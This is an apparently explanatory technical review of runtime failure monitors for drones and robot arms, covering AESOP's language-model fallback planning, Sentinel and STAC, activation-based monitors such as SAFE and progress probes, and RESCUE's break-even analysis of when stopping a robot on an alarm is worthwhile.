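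In test flights, a real drone had to land on a red box in a cluttered room. On one flight, the drone came across a keyboard, which was not in its records, so the fast detector raised an alarm and the drone slowed down. GPT-3.5 judged the keyboard harmless, and the drone landed. On another flight, a second drone was already sitting on the red box. The records included drones on the ground but none on the landing site, so the detector raised an alarm. GPT-3.5 sent the drone to a blue box instead, and to a holding zone when the blue box was occupied too.

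This division of labour avoids one weakness of the single-stage monitor, which had to predict from general knowledge what might cause a particular car to make mistakes. The approach works only if familiar scenes are safe. The simulated arm in the 2023 experiment often failed even on an ordinary table, and a detector of unfamiliar scenes would have missed those failures. AESOP is meant for a mature system that rarely fails in familiar conditions.

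Using two stages also changes the error rates. Suppose the fast detector flags 95% of dangerous anomalies and 5% of ordinary scenes, and the language model then flags 89% of the dangers and 10% of the ordinary scenes it receives, as GPT-4 did with chain of thought. The drone would divert for about 85% of the dangers (0.95 × 0.89) and 0.5% of the ordinary scenes (0.05 × 0.10). These figures come from different tests and assume that the two stages err independently, so they are only a rough guide. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but adds some misses, and it cannot catch dangers that the first stage overlooked.

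### Keeping the escape routes open

A correct verdict is useless if it arrives after the drone has passed the last place where it could have turned away. AESOP's planner uses model predictive control. Several times a second, it plans a few seconds ahead with a mathematical model of the drone's motion, carries out the first action, and plans again. In the simulation, each plan covered *T* = 40 steps of 0.1 seconds (4 seconds in total), and the planner allowed the language model up to *K* = 15 steps (1.5 seconds) to answer.

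Before the flight, engineers choose fallback zones, such as a field or a parking lot, where the drone can stay once it arrives.

1. In normal flight, it computes a route to the goal along with an escape route to each of several fallback zones. All these routes begin with the same action, so the drone's next move never puts those zones out of reach.
2. The escape routes must also agree with one another for the first *K* steps. If *uⁱ* and *uʲ* are the control commands on any two of them, then *uⁱ* = *uʲ* from the present until step *K*. Drawn on a map, they form a single path that splits into branches after 1.5 seconds.
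3. When the fast detector raises an alarm, the language model receives the scene and the list of zones still within reach. The planner keeps replanning while it waits, with one step less on the clock each time. The drone may still make progress towards its goal, but only through moves that keep every listed zone reachable. In practice, it slows down and descends.
4. If the verdict is "harmless", normal flight resumes. Otherwise the drone takes the branch to the zone that the language model chose.

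This resembles the Simplex architecture, except that a language model makes the switch instead of a verified rule.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the planner can find a route to at least one fallback zone at the outset, Theorem 1 in the paper guarantees that the drone will always respect its limits on position, speed and control, and that at least one zone will always remain within reach. If the language model chooses a zone, the drone will be inside it within *T* + 1 steps of the alarm and will stay there.

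The proof shows that a valid plan at one step ensures a valid plan at the next. After the drone carries out the first action of a valid plan, the rest of the plan is still valid. The planner can always add one more action at the end, because the drone can remain in a fallback zone after reaching it. During the wait, the planner shortens its deadlines by one step at a time, so the rest of the old plan still meets them.

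This argument holds only if the drone moves exactly as the planner's model predicts and the language model always answers within *K* steps. The real drone's motion differed slightly from the prediction near the blue box, where air pushed back up from the surface disturbed its landing. The planner's model did not include this effect.

Even when all of this holds, the theorem guarantees only that the drone reaches the zone the language model chose, not that the choice was good. If the language model dismisses a fire on the landing site as harmless, the drone can satisfy every condition of the theorem and land in the fire. The theorem also doesn't protect against anomalies that the fast detector misses. New dangers that appear during the wait can go undetected too, because the published algorithm doesn't run the fast detector again until it has a verdict.

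The 89% figure for GPT-4 covers only the choice between continuing and falling back. Picking the right fallback is harder, judging by the boat experiments of Christensen and colleagues. In 68% of 40 harbour scenes, their best system chose a path that most human raters found acceptable. Always holding position would have scored 45%, and always steering as far to starboard as possible would have scored 50%. The models were much better at describing the hazards and the sensible response than at picking a specific path on the image.

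### Five hundred simulated emergencies

The team compared AESOP with two other planners in 500 simulated flights, each with a dangerous anomaly at a random moment. A flight counted as a success if the drone safely reached the zone the language model had chosen.

The simplest planner flew on towards the goal until the language model's answer came and only then looked for an escape route. It succeeded in 15% of the flights. The second planner always kept several escape routes open but did not account for the delay, so it also continued as normal while the language model worked. By the time the answer arrived, the chosen zone was often out of reach, and this planner succeeded in 23% of the flights. AESOP succeeded in all 500 flights.

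The perfect score is unsurprising because the simulated drone satisfied the theorem's assumptions. The language model always answered in time, and the motion model was accurate. The run confirms that the planner works as the proof predicts, but it does not show whether the verdicts were right. The 23% result is more useful because it shows that keeping escape routes open helps little if the drone keeps flying while it waits.

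### How far the drone flies while it waits

The 1.5-second limit came from another group's report of GPT-4's response time in short conversational exchanges. The team's own timing test gave very different numbers for prompts that asked for a chain of thought. In one simulated flight, the drone averaged 2.5 metres per second. If it held that speed during the wait, it would cover these distances:

| Waiting time | Distance at 2.5 m/s |
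|---|---|
| 1.5 s, the limit in the simulation | 3.75 m |
| 3.1 s, GPT-3.5 with chain of thought, average | 7.75 m |
| 4.3 s, the limit for the real drone | 10.75 m |
| 18.9 s, GPT-4 with chain of thought, average | 47 m |

The model with the best judgement therefore took more than 12 times as long to answer as the simulation allowed. Its average answer took longer than the planner's 4-second plan, and the method requires *K* to be shorter than *T*. For the real drone, the team used GPT-3.5, which in the air taxi test missed 18% of the dangers and raised false alarms on 28% of the harmless anomalies. They also extended the plans to 10 seconds and limited the drone's speed to 1 metre per second. The 100% recovery rate, the 89% detection rate and the real flights each come from a different set-up.

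The limit for the real drone is also not a true upper bound on response time. The team sent GPT-3.5 the same kind of query 500 times and set *K* at 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile of the response times. About one answer in 20 would arrive late, and the theorem would then no longer apply. No answers were late during the test flights, but these involved few queries. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do if time runs out. A fairly simple remedy would be to have the planner pick a landing zone itself, since all the listed zones are still within reach at step *K*. The boat has a similar default. If the model times out or returns an unusable answer, the boat holds its position and notifies the operator.

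### Response times in 2026

Models are much better than they were at the time of GPT-4, but the delay remains. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) warns that the time a monitor takes to make a diagnosis may cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent.

Small models can now run on a drone's own computer. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports 0.032 seconds per token, or piece of a word, for a model with two billion parameters, and 0.110 seconds for one with seven billion. At those speeds, a 50-token answer would take 1.6 or 5.5 seconds, plus the time needed to process the image. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a four-billion-parameter model averaged 12.4 seconds per answer, with answers of about 335 tokens, on the type of computer that AESOP used.

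Response time depends heavily on the hardware. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that an 11-billion-parameter vision model answered in 3.5 seconds on a powerful graphics card and in 31 seconds on a weaker one. With the weaker card, the simulated drone had left its safe area by the time the answer arrived. A model with 1.8 billion parameters took 2.3 seconds on the same card.

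Large models on remote servers avoid the hardware problem but add a less predictable delay. In the *DynaHMRC* tests, GPT-4o's delay ranged from 2.5 to 14.1 seconds and averaged 6.1. The radio link can add more delay than the model. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* that their drone would need about 8 seconds just to transmit one small image.

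More thinking time brings only modest gains on some tasks. In the harbour scenes, GPT-4.1 took 5.7 seconds and scored 0.83 out of 1 for recognising the hazard, its implications and a sensible response. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting took 59 seconds and scored 0.87. The faster model is clearly the better choice here for a vehicle that has to act.

A late answer also describes a place the drone has already left. The drone in *Vision-Language Models as copilots for Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2026) therefore flies back to where it took the picture before following the model's instruction to turn. This works for a corridor or a parked car, but not for a cyclist, who keeps moving in the meantime.

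### Doing the slow work in advance

If the slow model can't answer in time during an emergency, it can do some of its work beforehand. Cai and colleagues have a tiny language model decide once for each kind of object whether it moves and how much room it needs. The drone stores the answer and reuses it. In 20 simulated flights through a town, the stored answers covered everything the drone met, so it made no new queries.

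An answer stored under "truck" applies to every truck, whatever it is carrying, so a system like this would have trouble with semantic anomalies such as the truck carrying traffic lights. The tiny language model also relied heavily on a library of safety notes and a strict answer format. With both, the drone landed successfully in 96% of trials in an open field with moving people. With the language model alone, it succeeded in 6%, well below the 34% it achieved with no language model.

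Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, address another weakness of AESOP. Engineers fix its fallback zones before the flight, so a parking lot chosen for landing may be crowded when the drone needs it. In their system, FORTRESS, a vision-language model takes about 6 seconds to look for possible landing spots during normal flight. Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list what could go wrong in these surroundings, such as high temperatures or people nearby. After an alarm, an embedding model compares the surroundings with this list in about 0.01 seconds, and a planner finds a route around the hazards in 1.3 seconds on average.

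In a room under construction, a walking robot using FORTRESS treated a ladder as safe and a person on a ladder as a hazard. With the best embedding model, the system's balanced accuracy on the robot's data was 90%, compared with 87% for o3-mini, a reasoning model that judged each description on the spot. With another embedding model, it was 66%. FORTRESS can also miss a danger that resembles nothing on its list, which is when a general model's judgement would be most valuable.

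### Using the general model only offline

Rewind-IL takes preparation furthest, because the vision-language model finishes its work before the robot starts. The specialist is a policy that controls two robot arms and has learned each task from 50 human demonstrations. Gemini 3.1 Pro marks moments in videos of the demonstrations when the task is in a good intermediate state, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. Rewind-IL stores the policy's internal representation of the scene at each of these checkpoints.

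At run time, the system tracks the last checkpoint the robot passed. It detects failures by comparing the policy's successive predictions, each of which covers a short sequence of future movements and overlaps with the one before. If a new prediction differs sharply from the previous one for the same moments, something unexpected has probably happened, so the arms return to the last checkpoint, clear the old plan and try again. All these checks take less than 0.2 milliseconds per step.

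The success rate rose from 67% to 80% across six tasks, with 20 attempts at each. In a harder test, a person interfered during every attempt until part of the task failed, for example by reopening a drawer that the robot had closed. The success rate in that test rose from 18% to 77%.

Zheng and colleagues also replaced parts of the system to find out which mattered most. With a different failure detector, success under interference was still 68%. It dropped to 21%, hardly better than with no recovery, when the arms moved back only until the alarm stopped instead of going to one of Gemini's checkpoints. The general model's main contribution was therefore to identify good places to restart, which it could do without watching the robot work.

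The drawback is that Rewind-IL has no general model available to judge a new situation. It moves the arms straight back to the checkpoint, on the assumption that nothing is in the way. If someone has since put a glass of water there, the system cannot detect it. The paper leaves checking the scene before a recovery to future work. The failure detector also depends on the policy behaving consistently when things go well. The policy was less consistent when folding a towel, and the detector caught only half of the failures on that task.

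## Robot policies watched by video models and by their own internal signals

Rewind-IL detects failures by checking whether a robot's successive plans agree. But a robot can also fail while its plans agree, for example by setting an object down in the wrong place. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sentinel, a monitor designed to catch both kinds of failure. A statistical check looks for erratic behaviour, such as jittering or knocking into things. A VLM checks video of the robot for steady failures, in which the robot stalls, drifts away or consistently does the wrong thing.

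Newer monitors use the robot policy's internal activations, the numbers its neural network computes when choosing an action. Some of them perform as well as an outside model with a tiny fraction of the compute, so a robot may not need a general-purpose model to monitor it.

### Comparing batches of plans

The specialists in the Sentinel tests were diffusion policies, each trained on 15 to 200 demonstrations of a single task. A diffusion policy starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements. Successive plans overlapped, as with Rewind-IL, because each covered 16 movements and the robot carried out only the first four or eight before planning again.

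Comparing two single plans doesn't work well, because the policy chooses partly at random. If a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, it may plan to go left now and right a moment later with nothing wrong. Sentinel's statistical check, called STAC, therefore draws a batch of 32 or 256 plans each time and compares whole batches. One way to do this is with a similarity function, *k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / *β*), which is 1 for identical movements and falls towards 0 as they diverge. If *a* and *a′* are plans from the old batch and *b* and *b′* are plans from the new one, the distance between the batches is

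*D* = mean *k*(*a*, *a′*) + mean *k*(*b*, *b′*) − 2 × mean *k*(*a*, *b*)

If both batches contain the same mixture of left and right, *D* is close to zero. It is large if the old plans all went left and the new ones all go right. STAC adds up the distances over the run,

*η* = *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *Dⱼ*

and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The total can reveal a slight but persistent jitter as well as a sudden change of plan.

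In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box with three lids. With boxes of unfamiliar sizes, the policy still succeeded 41% of the time, and STAC raised no alarm on 93% of those successes. A simpler check, which measured the distance from the old plan to the nearest new one, raised no alarm on only 27%. Three detectors that measured how unusual the scene looked flagged every success. Like the drone's fast detector, they treated anything unfamiliar as a reason for an alarm, but this policy often succeeded with unfamiliar boxes.

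### What the false-alarm bound covers

STAC needs only successful runs for calibration. The team recorded 50 for each simulated task and 10 for a real robot, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the runs' final scores. They first removed runs in which the robot succeeded but moved unacceptably, such as with a lot of jitter, because these would have made the monitor too tolerant. They also tried calibrating on the demonstrations the policy had learned from, but this caused many more false alarms because a policy soon gets into situations that its demonstrations don't cover.

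Proposition 1 in the paper limits the chance of a false alarm at any point during a new successful run to at most *δ*, a value the engineer chooses, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. The distances are never negative, so *η* never falls, and a run that crosses the threshold at any time also ends above it. This means only final scores matter for the proof. The new run's final score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the *M* calibration scores, so the engineer can keep the chance of a false alarm to at most *δ* by setting the threshold to the calibration score whose rank, counted from the lowest, is (*M* + 1)(1 − *δ*) rounded up.

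For 50 runs and a 5% limit, this is the 49th score. For 10 runs, it would be the 11th, which doesn't exist. The lowest limit that 10 runs can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9%, so the real robot had no 5% guarantee.

The bound applies to a whole run, so it is much more useful than the drone's 5% threshold, which applied to each check. But it holds only on average over possible sets of calibration runs, and only for successful runs in familiar conditions. It doesn't guarantee that STAC will catch any failures, and it doesn't cover the VLM's false alarms.

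### What the video model adds

The VLM receives about one frame per second from the start of the run, along with a detailed description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It writes its own questions about what the robot and the objects have done, answers them, and judges whether the robot can still finish in time. The team queried it twice per run.

The table shows the share of failures each monitor caught, followed by its false-alarm rate on successful runs. In the cloth task, the robots had to cover an object with a cloth and usually failed by letting go too early.

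| Monitor | Box, erratic failures | Cloth, steady failures | Box, steady failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99%, 6% | 12%, 7% | 65%, 3% |
| GPT-4o with video | 77%, 9% | 100%, 95% | 88%, 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with video | 55%, 65% | 79%, 16% | 81%, 69% |
| STAC and a VLM together | 100%, 13% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% |

Across the two tests of steady failures, STAC alone caught 44%, while STAC and the VLM together caught 93%, with a false-alarm rate 7 percentage points higher. Using both helps mostly because nobody has to know in advance how the robot will fail. When one monitor already suited the failures, adding the other mainly added false alarms. On the erratic failures, for example, adding the VLM raised detection from 99% to 100% and roughly doubled the false alarms.

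GPT-4o needed video for this task. When it received only the latest image of the box, it classified every run as a failure once the time was up. The image did not show that the lids had been open earlier, so GPT-4o could not detect that the robots had closed them.

The choice of VLM mattered just as much. GPT-4o was the best of three models on the box but almost useless on the cloth, where it flagged 95% of the successes as failures. The team therefore used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the cloth, with a majority vote over three prompts, which caught 85% of the failures with 7% false alarms. An engineer would have needed examples of failure to choose the model, although Sentinel supposedly needs none. All these models date from 2024 and are far behind today's, which may differ less from one another, but it still seems wise to test a monitor on the actual task.

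GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because steady failures are rarely urgent. That is true of a stalled arm, but not of one pouring coffee onto the table. The published detection times also apparently exclude this delay, because the team ran the monitors on recordings and noted which moment triggered the alarm. On the box task, which had a limit of 24 seconds, GPT-4o's alarms came at about 21 seconds on average. With the delay added, a typical alarm in live use would arrive after the run had ended.

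The only test on a real robot had 20 runs, in which the robot tried to push a chair under a table. STAC caught eight of the ten failures and GPT-4o caught nine. Together they caught all ten, with one false alarm in the ten successes. This is encouraging, but a monitor that misses one failure in five on average would still catch all ten about 11% of the time.

### Learning from the policy's activations

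Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a VLM and trained to output movements. A VLA can attempt many tasks, so training a separate monitor for each is impractical. *SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that uses a small network of one or two layers to turn activations from the VLA's last layer into a failure score. The network learns from successful and failed runs. In simulation, the monitor's detection score on tasks absent from its training averaged 77 or 78 out of 100, depending on the version, where 50 is guessing. On a real arm with 13 varied tasks, no monitor in the comparison scored above 64 on unseen tasks.

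SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did well until the last second. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a detector to find the most suspicious moment. Training requires the highest score in a failed run to exceed the highest score in a successful one, and scores after the sharpest jump to exceed, on average, those before it. Like SAFE, the method requires only a success or failure label for each training run. On a real robot arm, its balanced accuracy on unseen tasks was 91% in one task set and 97% in another, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE.

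Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, dispense with failed runs altogether. Their monitor is a linear probe, a weighted sum of about 2,000 activations from the VLA π0.5. They train it on successful demonstrations to estimate what share of the task remains. The correct answer at time *t* in a demonstration of length *T* is 1 − *t*/*T*, so nobody has to label anything. At run time, the monitor compares the estimate *r* with the share that should remain in a successful run of average length *μ*:

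*s* = *r* − (1 − *t*/*μ*)

If half the average time has passed and the probe estimates that 80% of the task remains, the score is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The monitor raises an alarm when the robot falls far enough behind, but never penalises it for being ahead of schedule.

### The probe against other monitors

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the monitors on 600 simulated runs, half of them failures, across six tasks. The first two columns show AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Robometer is an outside VLM trained to judge a robot's progress from video and the task instruction.

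| Monitor | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks | Failures caught at 5% false alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 64% | 0.026 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.93 | 0.90 | 77% | 0.12 ms |
| Robometer as released | 0.78 | not tested | 33% | 550 ms |
| Robometer retrained on these tasks | 0.92 | not tested | 72% | 550 ms |
| STAC | 0.48 | 0.48 | not tested | 0.40 ms |

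Though simple, the probe did nearly as well as the monitors trained on 300 failed runs. At the strict threshold, it missed more than a third of the failures. It had caught only 19% by the halfway point of an episode. It was also worse than SAFE at distinguishing the moments before a failure from those after it, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.89. An engineer who already has recordings of failures should probably train a monitor on them.

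STAC's result was no better than guessing, far below the 99% it achieved on the box. The earlier tests in *SAFE* offer a likely explanation. On unseen tasks, STAC scored 85 out of 100 with a VLA called π0-FAST but 48 with a related one, π0. In these simulations, π0-FAST mostly failed by making unstable movements that carried the arm out of the picture, which is the kind of failure STAC was built to detect. The tests also used 10 plans per batch, while Agia and colleagues had used up to 256. π0 takes about one and a half times as long to draw 10 plans as to draw one, so large batches are hard to use in practice. Park and colleagues found balanced accuracies between 49% and 67% for STAC across three VLAs. How well plan agreement works as a signal seems to depend on the policy.

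On a real arm, the probe's advantage is less certain than Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest. They ran 20 trials of each of six tasks, scored the monitors moment by moment, and reported averages of 0.78 for the probe, 0.75 for the retrained Robometer and 0.73 for SAFE. But a simple average of the six task scores gives 0.72 for the probe and 0.70 for Robometer. The best monitor by this measure was a version of FAIL-Detect, which learns what the activations look like in successful runs. It averaged 0.76, but the paper reports 0.69. The published averages may pool all the tasks before scoring, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

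The probe scored 0.26 on the task of pouring coffee beans into a bowl, much worse than guessing. Yet it scored 0.84 on that task when the team trained it without the task's data. Each task had only ten failures, so individual scores like these are not very reliable.

### How much of the score is a clock

Failed runs often last longer than successful ones because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. *SAFE* notes that in one simulator, a monitor that only tracked elapsed time would separate failures from successes perfectly. The tests in that simulator therefore compare all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one.

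Part of the progress probe's score, *t*/*μ*, depends only on elapsed time. Even if the probe's estimate never changed, the score would rise steadily and eventually flag any run that went on too long. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe no correction for run length, and they don't compare the probe with a monitor that uses elapsed time alone. Elapsed time can't explain the whole result, since Robometer's estimates were also compared with the expected progress at each moment and scored only 0.78 before retraining. But it is unclear how much the activations add. STAC's running total has a similar weakness, because it too can only grow as a run goes on.

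### How strong the outside models were

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe their probe as 5 to 20,000 times faster than a monitor based on an outside model. The upper figure is about right for Robometer, which takes 550 milliseconds to the probe's 0.026. The lower figure matches SAFE, but SAFE reads the policy's own activations, so it isn't an outside model. A robot arm can often wait half a second for a monitor's output, so the speed advantage matters more when the robot has little computing power to spare or when the alternative is a large remote model that takes many seconds.

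Robometer is also quite different from the general models that Sentinel used. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter VLM on more than a million recordings, covering 21 kinds of robot as well as human demonstrations. Bhardwaj and colleagues did not test a leading general model given just the video and a question, so their result doesn't show that a probe outperforms such a model.

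Park and colleagues compared their detector with a prompted general model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The detector had a balanced accuracy of 84%, against 71% for the VLM, and took 0.001 seconds per check instead of 2.3. But the VLM judged each run repeatedly, and a single "failure" verdict counted as an alarm, so it had many chances to raise a false one. The detector had also learned from labelled failures and used a threshold calibrated on successful runs, and the VLM was small by current standards. The comparison shows that a trained detector is better than a small VLM used naively, but it did not test stronger models.

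Liang and colleagues tested Robometer and GPT-5-mini on 100 real runs, 70 of them failures. Robometer's average F1 score was 81 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini's was 33. GPT-5-mini seems to have approved most of the failures, and on one task, pulling a tissue from a box, it caught none. But when most runs fail, a monitor can get a high F1 score just by raising many alarms. If failures count as the positive class, as is usual in failure detection, a monitor that flagged all 100 runs would score 82.

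The most informative comparison is with PaliGemma, the general VLM from which π0.5 was built. Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the same kind of linear probe on PaliGemma, and it scored 0.88 even though PaliGemma has had no training on robot actions. The probe on π0.5 scored 0.93 in the same test (the main results give 0.91). Learning to act seems to improve the signal, but most of it was already available in the general model. Much of the probe's advantage may therefore come from using a small trained readout instead of asking a model for an answer in words. Engineers could give an outside model such a readout too, although they would also have to run that model.

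### When the robot is steadily doing the wrong thing

An internal signal such as a progress probe's estimate can show that a robot policy has departed from its usual behavior, but it may not show that the behavior is wrong. Suppose a robot is told to put the blue cup on a tray and instead puts the red cup there, smoothly and at its usual speed. The probe has learned which activations occur when a task is nearly finished. If the policy has mistaken one cup for the other, its activations may be much the same as in a successful run. The probe's estimate of how much of the task remains would then fall as usual, and the monitor would not raise an alarm.

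Sentinel's cloth task is the clearest example of such a gap. The robots let go of the cloth too early while their successive plans agreed, and STAC caught 12% of the failures. Claude, which had a description of the goal and could see where the cloth ended up, caught 85%. This is good evidence that checking whether plans agree is not enough to detect failures. It doesn't show whether monitoring activations would be enough, because Agia and colleagues didn't test an activation monitor on this task.

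Activations can contain evidence of a mistake even when the robot carries on as normal. In two of the simulated runs that *SAFE* illustrates, the gripper missed the object and the arm went on to "place" it anyway. SAFE raised an alarm in both. The camera showed that the gripper was empty, and this apparently affected the activations but not the robot's behaviour. These are only examples, though, and SAFE had learned from failed runs, whose labels supplied an outside judgement about what counts as success. A detector trained this way can learn to recognise familiar kinds of mistake, but it has no labels to help it with new kinds.

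The main results for progress probes don't answer the question, because Bhardwaj and colleagues don't separate failures by kind. They mention that VLAs sometimes misunderstand instructions, but they count fetching the wrong object the same as freezing. The coffee-bean task is more relevant. Beans can spill even when the robot pours normally, and the team suggests that the activations then change too little to give a signal. This would explain the score of 0.26, but not the 0.84 from the probe trained without that task.

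The most direct evidence that a monitor can detect a robot doing the wrong task comes from Robometer, an outside monitor. During training, Liang and colleagues sometimes paired a video of a successful task with the instruction for a different one, and trained Robometer to score the pair as zero progress. They then tested it on successful videos from new scenes, scoring each video against every instruction in the sample. Robometer separated matching pairs from mismatched ones more clearly than the other models did, giving low scores to videos of tasks that were done well but didn't match the instruction.

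When Liang and colleagues retrained a robot policy using Robometer's scores as rewards, the policy's success rate on a simple task rose from 20% to 85%. It reached only 55% with rewards from RoboReward, another judge built on a VLM, because RoboReward often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object. So a monitor can be outside the policy and still miss this kind of error. RoboReward's training also included mismatched instructions, but evidently not in a way that prevented this scoring mistake.

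The mismatch test used finished demonstrations of different tasks, where a mismatch is easier to detect than when a robot is halfway through a task and has chosen the wrong cup. A better test would score internal and outside monitors only on runs in which a policy competently does the wrong thing at normal speed. An outside model should have an advantage there, since it can compare the scene with the instruction independently of the policy. The size of that advantage would depend partly on what the policy was built from, because a VLA built from a general model may share some of its monitor's blind spots.

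## When stopping a robot on an alarm costs more than it saves

Researchers usually grade a robot monitor, such as SAFE, by how well it separates failed runs from successful ones. An overseer also has to respond to each alarm. It might stop the arm, put the objects back and start again, but this takes time, and after a false alarm it throws away a run that would have succeeded. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off by restoring simulated robots to saved moments and comparing different responses. In its main tests, no monitor clearly did better than leaving the robot alone.

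### Why a good prediction may not justify acting

A failure prediction describes what will happen if nobody intervenes. Suppose a monitor gives two runs the same 80% risk of failure. In one, the gripper is holding a block loosely, and a second grasp would fix the problem. In the other, the block has already fallen out of reach. The predictions are equally good, but only the first robot would benefit from trying again.

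Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, found many such pairs among language-model agents doing simulated household tasks. They restored each run to an earlier point and, from there, tried carrying on, handing over to an expert, and giving up. Among the cases with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and giving up was best in 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score to match the real failure rates cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006. This did not improve the decisions, because the cases stayed in the same order.

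Training the monitor on the results of handing over, instead of on failures, did help. In a later test on 300 new tasks, a controller trained this way handed over to GPT-5.4 in 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. A controller that responded to predicted failure handed over in 48% and succeeded in 37%.

Interventions can also ruin runs that were going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an agent would fail. It was very good at this, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to at most 38%, while another's stayed at 70% with the gentlest version of the intervention.

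Vasudev and colleagues explain these results with two rates: the share of failing runs that an intervention rescues, *r*, and the share of successful runs that it disrupts, *h*. If the agent fails at a rate *p* without help, intervening raises its success rate only when *pr* is greater than (1 − *p*)*h*, which means

*p* > *h* / (*r* + *h*)

In a pilot on household tasks, a monitor's interventions rescued about 12% of failing runs and disrupted about 56% of successful ones. At those rates, intervening helps only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time and would lower the success rate of a more reliable one. This agent failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best version of the monitor raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%.

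Even when a retry after an alarm succeeds, the alarm may have contributed little, since a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers judge a coding agent's alarms by whether the response to them fixes the failure, and compare responses that use the same number of attempts.

### Replaying a robot from saved moments

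A simulator can show what would have happened if an engineer had responded differently, which nobody can find out with a real robot. RESCUE saves the complete state of the robot, the scene and the policy every 8 or 10 steps, then reruns the rest of the task from these checkpoints. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recorded 1,562 runs, of which 262 failed, and produced 128,340 alternative endings, which they call branches.

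The main tests used two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on 481 variants of simulated manipulation tasks. OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times and π0.5 failed 55 times. At each checkpoint, the team tried both letting the robot continue and running a fixed recovery script, in which the robot froze, sometimes lowered and opened its gripper, pulled back, and let the policy try again. The team ran at least four branches for each response, with small random changes to the arm's movements, and up to 16 where the result was close. They calculated the cost of a full reset instead of simulating it.

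A checkpoint counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate gave the robot at least a 50% chance of finishing within the original time limit. When OpenVLA-OFT continued on its own, only 14 of its 66 failed runs had a recoverable checkpoint. The other 52 were probably heading for failure almost from the start. With the recovery script, 33 of the 66 had a recoverable checkpoint. The same alarms would therefore be more useful to an engineer who had the script.

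The script did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of the 55 failures were recoverable with either response. The team also weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding noise to its movements, and in the noisier version the script reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

Alarms could also come too late. In the runs that OpenVLA-OFT could have saved by continuing, the last recoverable checkpoint typically came at step 44 of 220. One monitor, which counts how long the gripper has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks, raised its alarms on failed runs at step 133 on average. By then, a reset could usually save only time.

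### The break-even false-alarm rate

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate how many false alarms a monitor can raise before resetting the robot on every alarm stops being worthwhile. They measure all costs in resets and set the cost of each step of robot time, *c*, so that a typical successful run costs a tenth of a reset. For OpenVLA-OFT, such a run takes 97 steps, so *c* is about 0.00103.

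Start with the savings. A robot that fails runs until the time limit, *T*, and then needs a reset. If the monitor raises an alarm at step *t*, the robot still needs the reset, so the only saving is the remaining time, *c*(*T* − *t*). With a failure rate *p* and a detection rate *d*, the average saving per attempt is

*p* × *d* × *c*(*T* − *t*)

A false alarm costs much more. The robot would have finished at step *S*, but the monitor stops it at step *u*. This saves a little time, *c*(*S* − *u*), but adds a reset, which costs 1, and a fresh start. The fresh start costs *C*, the average cost of completing the task from the beginning, including any failed attempts along the way. The total loss from one false alarm is

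*L* = 1 + *C* − *c*(*S* − *u*)

If the monitor stops a share *f* of the runs that would have succeeded, the average loss per attempt is (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*. Setting the loss equal to the saving gives the break-even false-alarm rate:

*f*\* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c*(*T* − *t*) / *L*

The gripper monitor on OpenVLA-OFT had these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Failure rate, *p* | 13.7% |
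| Detection rate, *d* | 87.9% |
| Time limit, *T* | 220 steps |
| Average alarm on a failed run, *t* | step 133 |
| Natural length of the successful runs it stopped, *S* | 116 steps |
| Average false alarm, *u* | step 62 |
| Average cost of completing the task, *C* | 0.297 resets |

Each detected failure saves 87 steps, or about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm costs 1 + 0.297 − 0.056, or about 1.24 resets. One false alarm therefore cancels the savings from nearly 14 detected failures, and the break-even rate is

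*f*\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%

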